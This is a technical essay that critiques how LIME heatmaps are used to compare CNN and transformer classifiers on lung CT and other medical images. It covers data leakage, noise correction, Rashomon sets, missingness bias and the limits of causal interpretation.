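If they split the images at random, nearly every patient in the test set also appeared in the training set. If a patient has ten slices besides the one being tested, and 80% of all slices go to training, the chance that none of the ten do is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The networks could then have done well partly by matching a test slice to a similar slice from the same person. Ashames et al. (2023) complain that most deep learning papers on lung nodule classification shuffle images this way.

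This affects the heatmaps as well as the accuracy. Networks can use a person's ribs, body outline and blood vessels to help match two slices, so they could reach the right label from many different regions, few of which would matter for a new patient. The way the researchers split the data may therefore partly explain a low correlation between maps. Even with a clean split, a tenth of the data would have covered only about 11 patients, a small sample for a general claim about architectures.

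### Why 0.99 and 0.25 can occur together

The contrast between the two correlations is not very surprising, because training pushes all three networks towards the same labels but not towards the same heatmap. Any two accurate networks will have highly correlated predictions, however they work. The predictions of two perfect classifiers that always answered 0 or 1 would have a correlation of exactly 1.

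The predictions also agree more closely than the accuracies suggest. ResNet50 and the transformer differ by 4.86 percentage points in accuracy, so they must have labelled at least that share of the images differently. If all their probabilities had been close to 0 or 1, their correlation could have been at most about 0.91. A correlation of 0.99 is possible only if most of the images they labelled differently had probabilities near 0.5, such as 0.6 from one network and 0.4 from the other. The transformer's additional mistakes are therefore weak evidence that it worked differently.

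More fundamentally, the two correlations are based on different images. The networks agreed on intact slices, but LIME builds its maps from their outputs for slices with about half of the superpixels hidden. Two networks with the same outputs on all of those altered slices would have the same map, apart from chance error. If the maps differ by more than chance error, the networks must respond differently to partly hidden slices.

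Two networks that give the same diagnosis might produce different heatmaps because they rely on different regions, or because they respond differently to the altered copies. Suppose both rely on the same nodule, but one handles flattened patches well while the other answers "not cancer" whenever a third of the slice is hidden. The second network's map will consist mostly of small, noisy coefficients and will correlate weakly with the first, even though both networks use the nodule on the intact slice. Even the R² values that Poudel and Veksler left out would not settle which explanation is right. It would be more useful to run the networks on the same set of altered copies and see how closely their outputs agree.

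Of the three networks, only ResNet50 started from pretrained weights. So even if its maps differ from the others' for good reason, we cannot tell whether the architecture or the pretraining is responsible.

### How much chance error lowers the correlation

Chance error makes two maps look less alike than they are. Suppose that each map is the sum of a stable part, which every run of LIME would reproduce, and a random error. The correlation between two runs on the same network is then the stable part's share of the variation in the map. This is the map's repeatability. The errors add to the variation within each map, but if they are independent, they add nothing to what two networks' maps have in common. Therefore,

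observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(repeatability₁ × repeatability₂).

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two maps' repeatabilities estimates the true correlation, which is the one LIME would give for the two networks with an unlimited number of altered copies. The next table shows this estimate for an observed correlation of 0.25, assuming that both networks' maps are equally repeatable.

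| Repeatability of the maps | Estimated true correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 0.85 | 0.29 |
| 1.00 | 0.25 |

At a repeatability of 0.25, the networks could have identical underlying maps and chance error alone would explain the whole result, but at 0.85 it would explain almost none of it. Poudel and Veksler did not report a second run on any network, so we cannot tell where in the table their study belongs.

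Repeatability scores from other studies allow a rough estimate of the true correlation. It would be 0.28 using the score of 0.88 from Lindl and colleagues, which covers the ten strongest superpixels, and 0.58 using the score of 0.43 from Telnoff and colleagues, which covers every region of a scanned document. If Poudel and Veksler really used the straight-line distance, their maps may have been less repeatable than those in either study. The true correlation was therefore probably higher than 0.25, perhaps much higher, although chance error would have to be very large to hide near-perfect agreement.

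The formula may be less reliable if LIME used the same random copies for every network. The errors in the maps would then probably be similar, because the networks would be responding to the same accidental combinations of hidden regions. This could raise the observed correlation instead of lowering it. The formula also doesn't correct systematic errors, such as those from the fill. If the default fill barely changes the dark background around the body, the background will get a coefficient near zero for every network, which could make the maps look more alike than the networks are.

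According to a 1996 summary relayed in Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, such a correction can help show whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because two things are really unrelated. But it is no substitute for precise measurement, and researchers should not use corrected correlations in significance tests or compare them directly with uncorrected ones. For LIME, precise measurement is easy to get. Averaging ten runs with a repeatability of 0.5 raises the repeatability to 0.91, which removes most of the problem.

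### Mistakes and highlights outside the lung

Poudel and Veksler also claim that LIME's highlights lay mostly inside the lung when a network was right, and mostly outside it, on the chest wall or background, in every misclassified image. They show examples for each network but don't report how many correct predictions fit this pattern or how much of each highlighted area fell inside the lung.

The test set has 144 images, and the claim is based on 14 mistakes, some of which may involve the same slices. The missing counts matter because correct predictions are much more common than mistakes. Suppose the highlights lay outside the lung for all nine of the transformer's mistakes and for 14 of its 135 correct predictions, about a tenth. The transformer would then have classified 14 of the 23 images with highlights outside the lung correctly, so a reader who rejected all 23 predictions would be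 wrong more often than right.

LIME's default display could also create part of the pattern, because it shows only the regions that support the chosen label. When the network misses a tumour, that label is "not cancer". If the tumour lowered the label's probability, but not enough to change the diagnosis, the map leaves the tumour unmarked and highlights other regions. Poudel and Veksler do not say how many of the mistakes were missed cancers.

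*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested a related idea on two networks, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. It measured how concentrated the evidence was in each Grad-CAM map and checked whether this helped to identify wrong predictions. For findings that the networks had flagged as present, it found no evidence that it did.

Among findings that the DenseNet-121 had not flagged, the evidence in the maps was, perhaps surprisingly, more concentrated when the network had missed a real finding than when it had correctly reported nothing. These missed findings had strong evidence that fell just short of the threshold. The distance between the network's output and the threshold already revealed most of them. Adding the map measure to that distance raised the score for detecting errors (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) by at most 0.002 for the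 DenseNet-121 and 0.008 for the transformer.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* did not use LIME, and a heatmap can be concentrated without lying inside the lung. Still, the paper suggests that the lung CT study would have been stronger if it had compared heatmaps with predicted probabilities as ways to identify errors. If the transformer's additional mistakes had probabilities near the decision threshold, as the correlations imply, those probabilities alone might have identified them.

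### Ten copies of six architectures

Re Depaolini and Hasson's study of computer-generated pictures included several of the missing controls, though it was not medical. They used 1,367 pictures and six networks pretrained on other images: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins. Barlow Twins is a ResNet50 trained without labels to match altered versions of the same picture.

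The researchers froze each pretrained network and trained a small network, called a head, to predict an authenticity rating from the frozen network's features. They did this ten times per architecture, with different random starting weights and splits of the pictures. They then used LIME to make heatmaps for every copy, with up to 150 superpixels and 1,200 altered pictures per map. Each superpixel had a 70% chance of staying visible, so the altered pictures were closer to the originals than in default LIME.

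| Architecture | Correlation with people's ratings | Correlation of LIME maps between copies | Overlap of the top 5% (Jaccard index) | Mean R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

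Copies of the same architecture had similar maps, with average correlations between 0.76 and 0.88, but their strongest regions varied a good deal. Two copies with a Jaccard index of 0.52 shared about 68% of their top 5%, and two with an index of 0.39 shared about 56%. A reader who looks only at the brightest patches will see more disagreement than the correlations suggest.

Agreement between architectures was much weaker. For each picture, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten maps from each architecture and compared the averages. They describe the LIME correlations as relatively low overall and highest between the two VGG networks, which have very similar designs. When they masked small squares of the picture and used no surrogate, the correlations were close to zero on average, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. Grad-CAM gave moderate correlations.

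Chance error can hardly explain these low values. If single maps correlate at r, the repeatability of an average of ten is

10r / (1 + 9r),

provided that their errors are independent. This gives 0.97 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.99 for Barlow Twins. By the noise formula, the remaining error would lower the correlation between their averages by only about 2%. The same comparison with single maps would have lowered it by about 18%.

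The surrogates' fit is a more serious concern. The average R² was between 0.44 and 0.60, and for individual pictures it ranged from 0.21 to 0.82. With 150 superpixels and 1,200 altered pictures, even pure noise would give an R² of about 0.13, so the true fit was probably somewhat worse. Two architectures could have more in common than their LIME maps show if the surrogates missed what they share. This is less likely because direct masking, which doesn't use a surrogate, also showed little agreement.

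There is also evidence besides the heatmaps that some of the networks used different information. People tended to find high-quality pictures authentic, so a network could predict authenticity ratings fairly well by judging quality. After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the influence of quality, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with the authenticity ratings (0.01 and 0.03), while the correlations for the other four architectures were between 0.15 and 0.24. The difference between heatmaps was thus accompanied by a difference measured in another way, and the claim about lung CT lacks this kind of support.

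### What the frozen networks leave out

The comparison within architectures is too favourable in one respect, because Re Depaolini and Hasson froze the pretrained networks. All ten copies of an architecture therefore had exactly the same features and differed only in the head. The correlations of 0.76 to 0.88 show that different heads tended to use the same features. They are weak evidence about whole networks trained again from new random weights, whose heatmaps might be much less similar.

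It is hard to say how much of the disagreement between architectures is due to architecture, because when Re Depaolini and Hasson switched architectures, the pretrained weights and sometimes the pretraining method also changed. Two ResNet152 networks pretrained separately might disagree almost as much as a ResNet152 and a DenseNet161. Arun and colleagues retrained networks of the same architecture on chest X-rays and found that the highest and lowest similarity scores were both lower between architectures than within one, but they did not test LIME.

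The frozen design is a reasonable guide to only one of the three networks in the lung CT study, Poudel and Veksler's ResNet50, which was also frozen. Retrained copies of it might well have had similar maps. They trained the CNN and the transformer from scratch, so those networks' maps could have varied much more by chance. If the maps from two copies of the same CNN had also correlated at 0.25, the low correlation between the CNN and the transformer would not be evidence of a difference between architectures.

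The pictures also differ from scans in that many parts of a picture can make it look artificial, whereas a lung nodule is in one place. Heatmaps from networks that have learned to detect nodules may therefore have less room to differ, but those from networks that have learned to recognise patients or scanners may have more.

### An older test that measured something else

Researchers had noticed the effect of retraining on medical images several years earlier. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) trained a DenseNet-121 several times to detect oedema on chest X-rays, changing only the random seed or the order of the training images. They used 77,483 X-rays, 47.2% of which showed oedema, and the networks were about 76% accurate. They explained the predictions with SHAP and integrated gradients, not LIME.

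They reported that the explanations had a consistency of only 33% for SHAP and 17% for integrated gradients. It is tempting to read this as a third of the highlighted area staying the same after retraining, but the measure works differently. For each pair of networks, Watson and colleagues trained a simple classifier to look at a heatmap and decide which of the two networks it belonged to. If M is the classifier's accuracy, the consistency is

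C = 1 − 2 · |M − 0.5|,

averaged over all pairs. When the classifier can only guess, M is 0.5 and the consistency is 1. When it is always right, the consistency is 0. A consistency of 33% therefore means that the classifier identified the right network about 83% of the time.

Consistency can be very different from the overlap between maps. If two networks have identical heatmaps except that one always gives a corner of the X-ray a slightly higher score, the maps correlate almost perfectly, but the classifier can tell the networks apart from that corner alone, so the consistency is 0. If every heatmap from both networks is random noise of the same kind, two maps of the same X-ray have nothing in common, but the classifier can't tell the networks apart, so the consistency is 1. Because the measure detects even small systematic differences between networks but misses random ones of any size,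 we can't compare the 33% with a LIME correlation of 0.25 or a Jaccard index of 0.52.

Watson and colleagues compared the neural networks with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, on handwritten digits. The support vector machine reached a consistency of 94%, while single neural networks scored no higher than 7%. This difference is unsurprising. Training a support vector machine is a problem with one best solution, so a new seed should barely change the result, while a neural network can end up with many different sets of weights.

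They argued that the inconsistency came from the networks themselves, because it was only weakly related to standard measures of explanation quality. They also compared the layers of retrained digit networks and found that the final layers were similar but the earlier ones differed considerably. This is consistent with the networks reaching similar outputs through different intermediate features. The X-ray heatmaps differed over the lungs and heart as well as in the background. Combining three DenseNet-121 networks into one raised the accuracy to about 81% but left the consistency at 34%.

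Later work treated this instability as established and looked for summaries less affected by it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into regions and correlates how strongly different networks rely on each region. Most of these correlations stayed highly stable when its networks (ResNet50 and InceptionV3) started from different seeds, although the individual maps could vary.

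### Average maps can agree when individual maps do not

Measured agreement also depends on whether researchers compare maps of single patients or averages over many. *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis* compared a CNN with a vision transformer on brain MRI. It averaged each network's maps for Alzheimer's disease and took the top 10% of the area. The Dice coefficient, here the share of that area that the two networks had in common, would be about 0.10 for random selections.

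On coronal slices, which divide the brain into front and back, LIME heatmaps from a CNN and a transformer overlapped with a Dice coefficient of 0.67, the highest agreement of the methods compared. On sagittal slices, which divide it into left and right, heatmaps from the two architectures overlapped little or not at all. Both comparisons concerned the same disease, so agreement between a CNN's and a transformer's heatmaps can vary even for one disease.

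The result for coronal slices is the best evidence here that a CNN and a transformer can have similar LIME maps on medical images. But it describes average maps, and averaging removes random error and also much of what is particular to each patient. Two networks could both rely on the middle of the brain in general and still highlight different regions in most patients. The 0.67 therefore doesn't contradict the low correlations on lung CT, and it would not reassure a doctor with only one patient's map.

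### Whether disagreement is a problem

Some systems let several networks vote on a diagnosis and treat agreement as a sign of confidence. Based on their results, Poudel and Veksler warn that agreement between predictions does not show that the networks reason alike. They are right, even if chance error explains all of the low correlations they found, because predictions alone cannot show which regions a network used.

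But networks do not need to rely on the same cues for their vote to be useful. If three networks all rely on the same hospital marker, they will agree on the wrong answer when the marker is misleading, and their heatmaps will agree too. Networks that rely on different cues are less likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement is better evidence. Re Depaolini and Hasson found that averaging the predictions of all 60 networks raised the correlation with people's ratings to 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the best single architecture, even though the architectures' heatmaps had little in common. For a vote, checking how often the networks make the same mistakes is more useful than checking how similar their heatmaps are.

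Agreement between heatmaps is not a good sign of accuracy either. Re Depaolini and Hasson tested whether the retrained copies made more accurate predictions for pictures on which their Grad-CAM maps were similar. The correlations between agreement and prediction error ranged from −0.14 to 0.10, and none was statistically significant.

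## Why equally accurate networks can rely on different regions

Training rewards a network for giving the right labels, and several different rules can give the right labels for the same scans. A Rashomon set is the set of models that perform about equally well on one task. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define the set with a tolerance ε:

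R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }.

Here F is a collection of candidate models, L(f) is the share of test cases that model f gets wrong, and L* is the lowest such share in the collection. With ε = 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The CNN and ResNet50 from the lung CT study are both in this Rashomon set, but the less accurate transformer is not.

### Two signs that always occur together

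Suppose every diseased scan shows both a nodule and a swollen lymph node, and healthy scans show neither. A "nodule network" outputs 1 if it detects a nodule and 0 otherwise. A "lymph node network" does the same for a swollen lymph node. An "either-sign network" outputs 1 if it detects at least one of the two signs.

| What the image shows | Found among real scans? | Nodule network | Lymph node network | Either-sign network |
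|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither sign | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nodule only | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lymph node only | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The networks give the same answer on every real scan, so no test set of real scans can distinguish them. LIME can, because half of its altered copies of a diseased scan show exactly one of the two signs, and on those copies the nodule network and the lymph node network always give opposite answers.

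Suppose that LIME divides the scan into ten superpixels, with the nodule in one and the lymph node in another, and gives all copies equal weight. For the nodule network, the nodule gets a coefficient of 1 and everything else gets 0, and for the lymph node network, the lymph node gets the 1 instead. The either-sign network outputs 1 in every copy with the nodule on and in half of the copies with the nodule off, so the nodule gets a coefficient of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The lymph node also gets 0.5.

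Each map has a mean of 0.1. The correlation between the maps of the nodule network and the lymph node network is therefore

(0 − 10 · 0.1²) / (1 − 10 · 0.1²) = −0.1 / 0.9 ≈ −0.11,

even though their predictions on real scans correlate perfectly. The either-sign network's map correlates at 0.67 with each of the others. So the low correlations between the lung CT maps would be possible even if all three networks had used genuine signs of cancer.

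Networks with identical maps can also respond differently when a region is hidden, as in the earlier example with three superpixels. A "both-signs network" that outputs 1 only if it detects both the nodule and the lymph node gets the same coefficients as the either-sign network, 0.5 and 0.5, and the surrogate's R² is 0.67 for each. But hiding only the nodule on the original scan changes the both-signs network's output from 1 to 0 and doesn't affect the either-sign network's output.

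*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Müller and colleagues trained models from different starting weights to give exactly the same outputs on a dataset. The explanations for those outputs still differed significantly between models.

It is not obvious whether an explanation should reveal a difference between networks that never shows up on real data. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes that explanations should differ when models use different internal mechanisms, and that they should not depend on how a model treats unrealistic inputs. Both proposals sound reasonable, but they conflict for the nodule network and the lymph node network, which have different mechanisms but differ in their outputs only on images that never occur.

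Rawal and colleagues developed a quality score for tabular data that follows their principles and measures how well an explanation's top-ranked features predict the model's outputs on real cases. If a table recorded the two signs as two columns, "lymph node" would get a perfect score as an explanation of the nodule network, since the lymph node is present exactly when that network outputs 1. LIME would correctly identify the nodule, but only because it uses images that no patient could produce.

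### Random seeds and the order of the training data

When a scan contains redundant evidence, chance can decide which part of that evidence a network learns to use. Apicella and colleagues tried to separate the sources of this randomness. They trained pools of 100 networks in which only one factor varied: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. In a further pool, all three varied. They then compared the most important features for pairs of networks that gave the same label to the same input, so that differences between the maps could not be due to different predictions.

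Apicella and colleagues found that, on tabular data, changing the starting weights generally led to less overlap between explanations than changing the data order or dropout did. On two collections of small images, which they classified with a ResNet-20, the effects of the three changes differed much less. They suggest that one reason might be the larger number of features in an image, which makes accidental overlap more likely. But two random selections of 10% of the features share a tenth of their members on average, whether there are 64 features or 3,072. The networks used for images also had a different architecture, so the experiment can't show why the results differed.

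Widening the tolerance ε admitted more networks but hardly changed the overlap between image maps. The disagreement between maps therefore did not come from including slightly less accurate networks. Apicella and colleagues used four explanation methods, including occlusion but not LIME, and caution that low overlap is not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms.

Networks with nearly equal accuracy sometimes labeled the same image differently. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy typically varied by less than half a percentage point within a pool, but at least two networks in the Rashomon set gave different labels on up to about half of the test images. This measure is strict, because an image counts even if only one network out of 100 differs from the rest.

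Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much of a map stays the same when a network is retrained. They trained 30 ResNet18 networks with accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1% and computed each network's gradient map for the same photograph. They treated the average map as the signal and the standard deviation across networks as the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 0.59, so the noise was about 70% stronger than the signal.

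In a separate comparison, fixing the starting weights raised the signal-to-noise ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random choices during training were enough to keep the noise stronger than the signal. Woerl and colleagues also found that maps tended to be noisier for deeper networks and less noisy for wider ones. LIME's maps varied enough to suggest different explanations too, although some of that variation may have come from LIME's own random sampling.

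### Pretraining and the number of layers retrained

Pretraining gives a network features before it processes its first scan, and those features may make some evidence easier to use. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, using brain MRI slices with artificial lesions so that they knew where the relevant evidence was. They took slices from about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five bright spots to each. The spots in a slice were either all compact or all irregular, and the network had to classify the slice by spot type.

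The network was a VGG-16, a CNN with five blocks of convolutional layers. One version started from ImageNet weights, and the other from weights trained to tell male from female brains on MRI slices without lesions. Oliveira and colleagues then retrained one to five of the blocks and froze the rest. They scored each heatmap by selecting its strongest pixels, as many as there were lesion pixels in the slice, and calculating the share that lay inside the lesions.

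The networks pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate. But among networks of similar accuracy, those pretrained on MRI gave maps that matched the lesions better with every explanation method tested. The difference was clearest when the researchers had retrained only one or two blocks. Retraining more blocks generally improved the maps, though for some methods the improvement stopped or slightly reversed at four blocks. The maps' scores also varied widely between slices, even among those every network had classified correctly.

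Heatmaps from networks pretrained on ImageNet may highlight the wrong place even when the networks do not rely on it. Oliveira and colleagues suspect that leftover features for everyday objects disturb the maps, because methods that work backwards through a network pass through those features. All seven methods they used rely on gradients or similar backward calculations. LIME does not, so it might be less affected.

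The other explanation is redundancy: all the lesions in a slice were of the same type, so a network could classify the slice from one lesion and ignore the rest. If a slice had four lesions of equal size and a network used only one, a map that gave the other three no more weight than the background would score about 0.25, even if it described the network perfectly. The maps did often leave out some lesions. The experiment shows that the pretraining task can change a heatmap even when accuracy is equal, but it doesn't show how much of the change comes from the network and how much from the heatmap method.

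### Local filters and image-wide attention

Architecture affects which combinations of evidence are easy to learn. In a CNN, information spreads across the image gradually, layer by layer. After six layers of 3×3 filters, a unit has received information from an area only 13 pixels wide, unless the network shrinks the image along the way. A vision transformer can combine information from both lungs in its first layer.

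A CNN could plausibly learn the texture of a nodule more easily, while a transformer could more easily learn to compare the two lungs. LIME maps are a poor way to test this, because architectures also differ in how they respond to hidden patches.

### How networks react to blanked patches

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared how a ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a small vision transformer, respond when parts of ImageNet photographs are removed. For the ResNet-50, they blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares. For the transformer, they removed the corresponding patches from its input altogether, which is possible because a transformer works on a set of patches and doesn't need a complete grid.

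The ResNet-50 often responded to the black squares as if they were the subject of the picture. It labelled a partly hidden flatworm "crossword puzzle", and across many photographs its labels shifted towards ones such as "maze" and "carton". Once a quarter of the picture was black, its labels were largely unrelated to the original object. They changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first. The transformer usually kept its original label or gave a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

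Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias, and it seriously affected LIME. They made maps with eight fill colours and compared the top regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet-50, the maps agreed little better than random ones. The transformer's maps agreed perfectly, but only because its patches were removed instead of filled with a colour.

They also tested whether a map was specific to its network. For each network, they hid the regions ranked highest by each of four maps: its own LIME map, one from a copy trained with another seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one.

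| Map used to choose the hidden regions | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | about as many changed answers as random | most changed answers |
| Same architecture, other seed | about as many as random | second most |
| Other architecture | about as many as random | few |
| Random | the baseline | few |

For the transformer, the map from a copy trained with another seed did better than random but worse than the transformer's own map, as one would expect if retrained copies rely on partly different regions. The test also used black squares, which changed the ResNet-50's answers wherever they were, so the ResNet-50's results don't show that its LIME maps were useless. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 on pictures with half of the squares blacked out, its own map did best.

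The main experiments don't compare the architectures under the same conditions, because the transformer's inputs never contained black squares. Default LIME changes only pixels, so it can't remove patches from a transformer's input. Removing them requires modifying how the network runs, which is impossible with a closed commercial product.

Black squares can also mislead transformers. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labelled "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across the dataset, black squares pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when they did not cover the centre of the image, where tumours were most likely to be.

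One proposed correction leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its raw output scores z to Wz + b, choosing the numbers in W and b so that the labels for altered scans match those for the intact scans. A network with two labels needs only six numbers. On brain MRI, the regions that LIME ranked highest in the corrected network better preserved the original prediction on their own.

However, the correction targets the label "tumor" even when the black squares cover the tumour, so it can't distinguish a bias from a justified change of answer. The resulting heatmap also describes the corrected network, which may respond differently from the original.

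Missingness bias can also add a false highlight to a map. Suppose two networks detect only the nodule, but one halves its output whenever a superpixel beside the heart is black, because the black patch looks like healthy, air-filled lung. With equal weights, LIME gives that network coefficients of 0.75 for the nodule and 0.25 for the superpixel beside the heart. The other network's map has 1 for the nodule and 0 everywhere else. A reader would think the first network uses tissue beside the heart, although that superpixel's content has never influenced a diagnosis.

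### "The maps differ, so at least one network is wrong"

People may draw this conclusion when two accurate networks highlight different parts of the same scan. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The two maps differ by more than LIME's chance error.
2. If the maps differ by more than chance error, the networks rely on different regions of the real scan.
3. Only one region contains valid evidence for the diagnosis.
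4. A network that relies on any other region is wrong.

Rerunning LIME on each network can show that the difference between their heatmaps is larger than chance error. It is much harder to justify concluding that the networks rely on different regions of the real scan. If a network reacts to a black patch beside the heart, its heatmap can highlight that region even if the network doesn't rely on it in the real scan, and using a million altered copies would not fix this.

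When a disease has several signs, more than one region can contain valid evidence. The nodule network and the lymph node network rely on different regions, and both regions show the disease. Rawal and colleagues similarly criticise researchers who grade image explanations by whether they select the "correct" region, because this rewards the same map for every network, even if the networks recognise the object from different pixels.

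The last premise is ambiguous because "wrong" can mean that a network gives the wrong label, uses a cue unrelated to the disease, or will fail on future patients. Neither the nodule network nor the lymph node network is wrong in the first two senses. Whether either will fail in future depends on which patients it is used on.

If two networks' heatmaps are made with the same superpixels and fill but differ by more than chance error, the networks respond differently to some of the altered copies. They might also disagree on a real scan, such as one from a patient with a nodule but no swollen lymph node. If one network answers "cancer" and the other "not cancer", one of them is wrong. When heatmaps disagree, it therefore makes sense to look for real scans that show only one of the highlighted features and check which network gets them right.

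Disagreement also limits what either map can show about the disease. Woerl and colleagues conclude that explanations of data from single networks are "at least incomplete". The nodule network's map can fully explain that network and still leave out half of the visible signs of the disease.

### Networks that agree can share a mistake

Disagreement between heatmaps doesn't show that a network is wrong, nor does agreement show that the networks are right, because networks that share a shortcut have matching maps too. If every diseased scan in the training data has a hospital marker, a hundred networks might all learn to use it, and all of them would fail at a hospital that puts the marker on every scan or on none.

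Ten networks trained on the same data do not provide independent evidence, because they can all learn to rely on the same misleading cue, such as a marker in the images. Training them on separate random subsets would not solve the problem, since the marker would be in every subset. Data from hospitals with different practices would be more useful, because a cue that works at only one hospital would predict the label less well across the combined data.

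LIME itself can also make models appear to agree on which features matter. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) compared LIME with SHAP on two tabular datasets. For wine quality, 27 models of two types had similar accuracy. LIME ranked the same feature first for essentially every pair of models on every test case, while SHAP ranked different features first for 12% of the pairs. For house prices, the top feature differed in 3% of the comparisons with LIME and 10% with SHAP.

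At one point, the paper treats the models' agreement on the wine data as a sign that they reflect the true importance of the features. Later, it leaves open whether one feature really dominates or LIME makes different models look alike. The more cautious reading is better, because SHAP showed differences between the same models.

But SHAP's additional disagreements may not be real either. When two models had different top features, Spieker and colleagues checked whether each model was more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. On house prices, the check failed in 72% of cases for LIME and 76% for SHAP, so many of the disagreements seem to have come from the explanation method. Images may behave differently because they have many more features and more redundant evidence, although a shared fill can also make LIME maps look alike.

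### Averaging the maps of many networks

Woerl and colleagues recommend training tens of networks and averaging their maps. If the networks are independent samples of what training can produce, the noise in the average is divided by the square root of the number of networks. If one network has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59, an average over 30 would have a ratio of about 3.2. Training this many networks takes a lot of computation, but averaging their maps removes much of the influence of the random seed.

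Whether the average map is useful depends on the question. Woerl and colleagues use the networks only as tools to learn which features of the data predict an outcome. If half of the trained networks detect the nodule and half detect the lymph node, the average map gives each sign 0.5, so it shows both, which no single map does. But the average is misleading for a hospital that uses the nodule network. It suggests that the lymph node matters to that network and that hiding the nodule would lower the output by only 0.5, when the output would actually fall by 1. The average map would suit a hospital that made its diagnosis by averaging the networks' probabilities.

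The proportions in an average map are hard to interpret, even for learning about the disease. If nine networks out of ten detect the nodule because it is easier to learn, the average gives 0.9 to the nodule and 0.1 to the lymph node, although both signs are equally informative. Averaging also keeps any bias the networks share, so if they all use the hospital marker, the marker will stand out more clearly in the average map. Woerl and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove the influence of architecture either, because it is unclear which architectures an average should include.

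Xu, Anguita and colleagues found in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* that combining maps did not always improve them. They averaged maps from ten explanation methods for one network, a ResNet-18 that classified skin lesions, then hid the 20 highest-ranked patches and measured performance. A lower score means a better map, and the score fell to 0.57 with the average and to 0.52 with the best single method. This comparison favors the single method, because a user would not know in advance which of the ten was best. Combining a selected group of the maps by rank lowered the score to 0.49. These results come from different methods applied to one network, so they are only indirect evidence about averaging maps from many networks.

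Apicella and colleagues advise publishing any average map alongside a measure of how much the networks disagree, such as the standard deviation or how often each feature is among the most important. In the two-signs example, an average of 0.5 for each sign could come from an equal mix of nodule networks and lymph node networks, or entirely from either-sign networks. The standard deviation is 0.5 in the mixed group and 0 in the other. For a patient with only one of the signs, half of the mixed group would miss the disease, but all of the either-sign networks would detect it.

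## Why influence on the prediction does not show a causal link to the disease

The nodule and the swollen lymph node in the two-signs example were both signs of disease. But a network can also use parts of a scan that contain no information about the disease, and LIME can highlight those parts just as strongly.

### Three claims about a highlighted region

When LIME colours a patch of lung, a reader could take the colour to support any of these claims:

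- Influence: changing the patch changes the network's output.
- Association: the patch looks different, on average, in patients with the disease and patients without it.
- Disease effect: the disease produced what the patch shows.

LIME tests only for influence, and the three claims can come apart.

| Region | Influence | Association | Disease effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule that the network relies on | yes | yes | yes |
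| Chest drain in a patient with a collapsed lung | yes | yes | yes, through the treatment |
| Marker from a hospital with many cancer patients | yes | yes | no |
| Background that the network uses to correct for brightness | yes | no | no |
| Swollen lymph node that the network ignores | no | yes | yes |

Even a feature caused by the disease may be useless for diagnosis. For example, a collapsed lung leads to a chest drain, but only after a doctor has found the collapse.

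### An experiment on the network, not on the patient

LIME switches superpixels on and off at random, so the copies with a given superpixel on differ from those with it off only in that superpixel and by chance. Randomized medical trials work the same way: patients are assigned to a treatment at random, and their average outcomes are compared. When all copies have equal weight, a superpixel's coefficient in Garreau and Mardaoui's formula is the difference between the network's average prediction with the superpixel on and with it off. Apart from chance error, the coefficient therefore measures the superpixel's causal effect on the network's prediction.

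Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain why we can say that an input influenced the prediction without knowing anything about the disease. They distinguish the true features of an object from the inputs fed into the algorithm. The two are normally identical, but an experimenter can change the input and leave the object alone. The inputs cause the output regardless of how the true features are causally related to each other. Their argument concerns Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, but it also applies to LIME.

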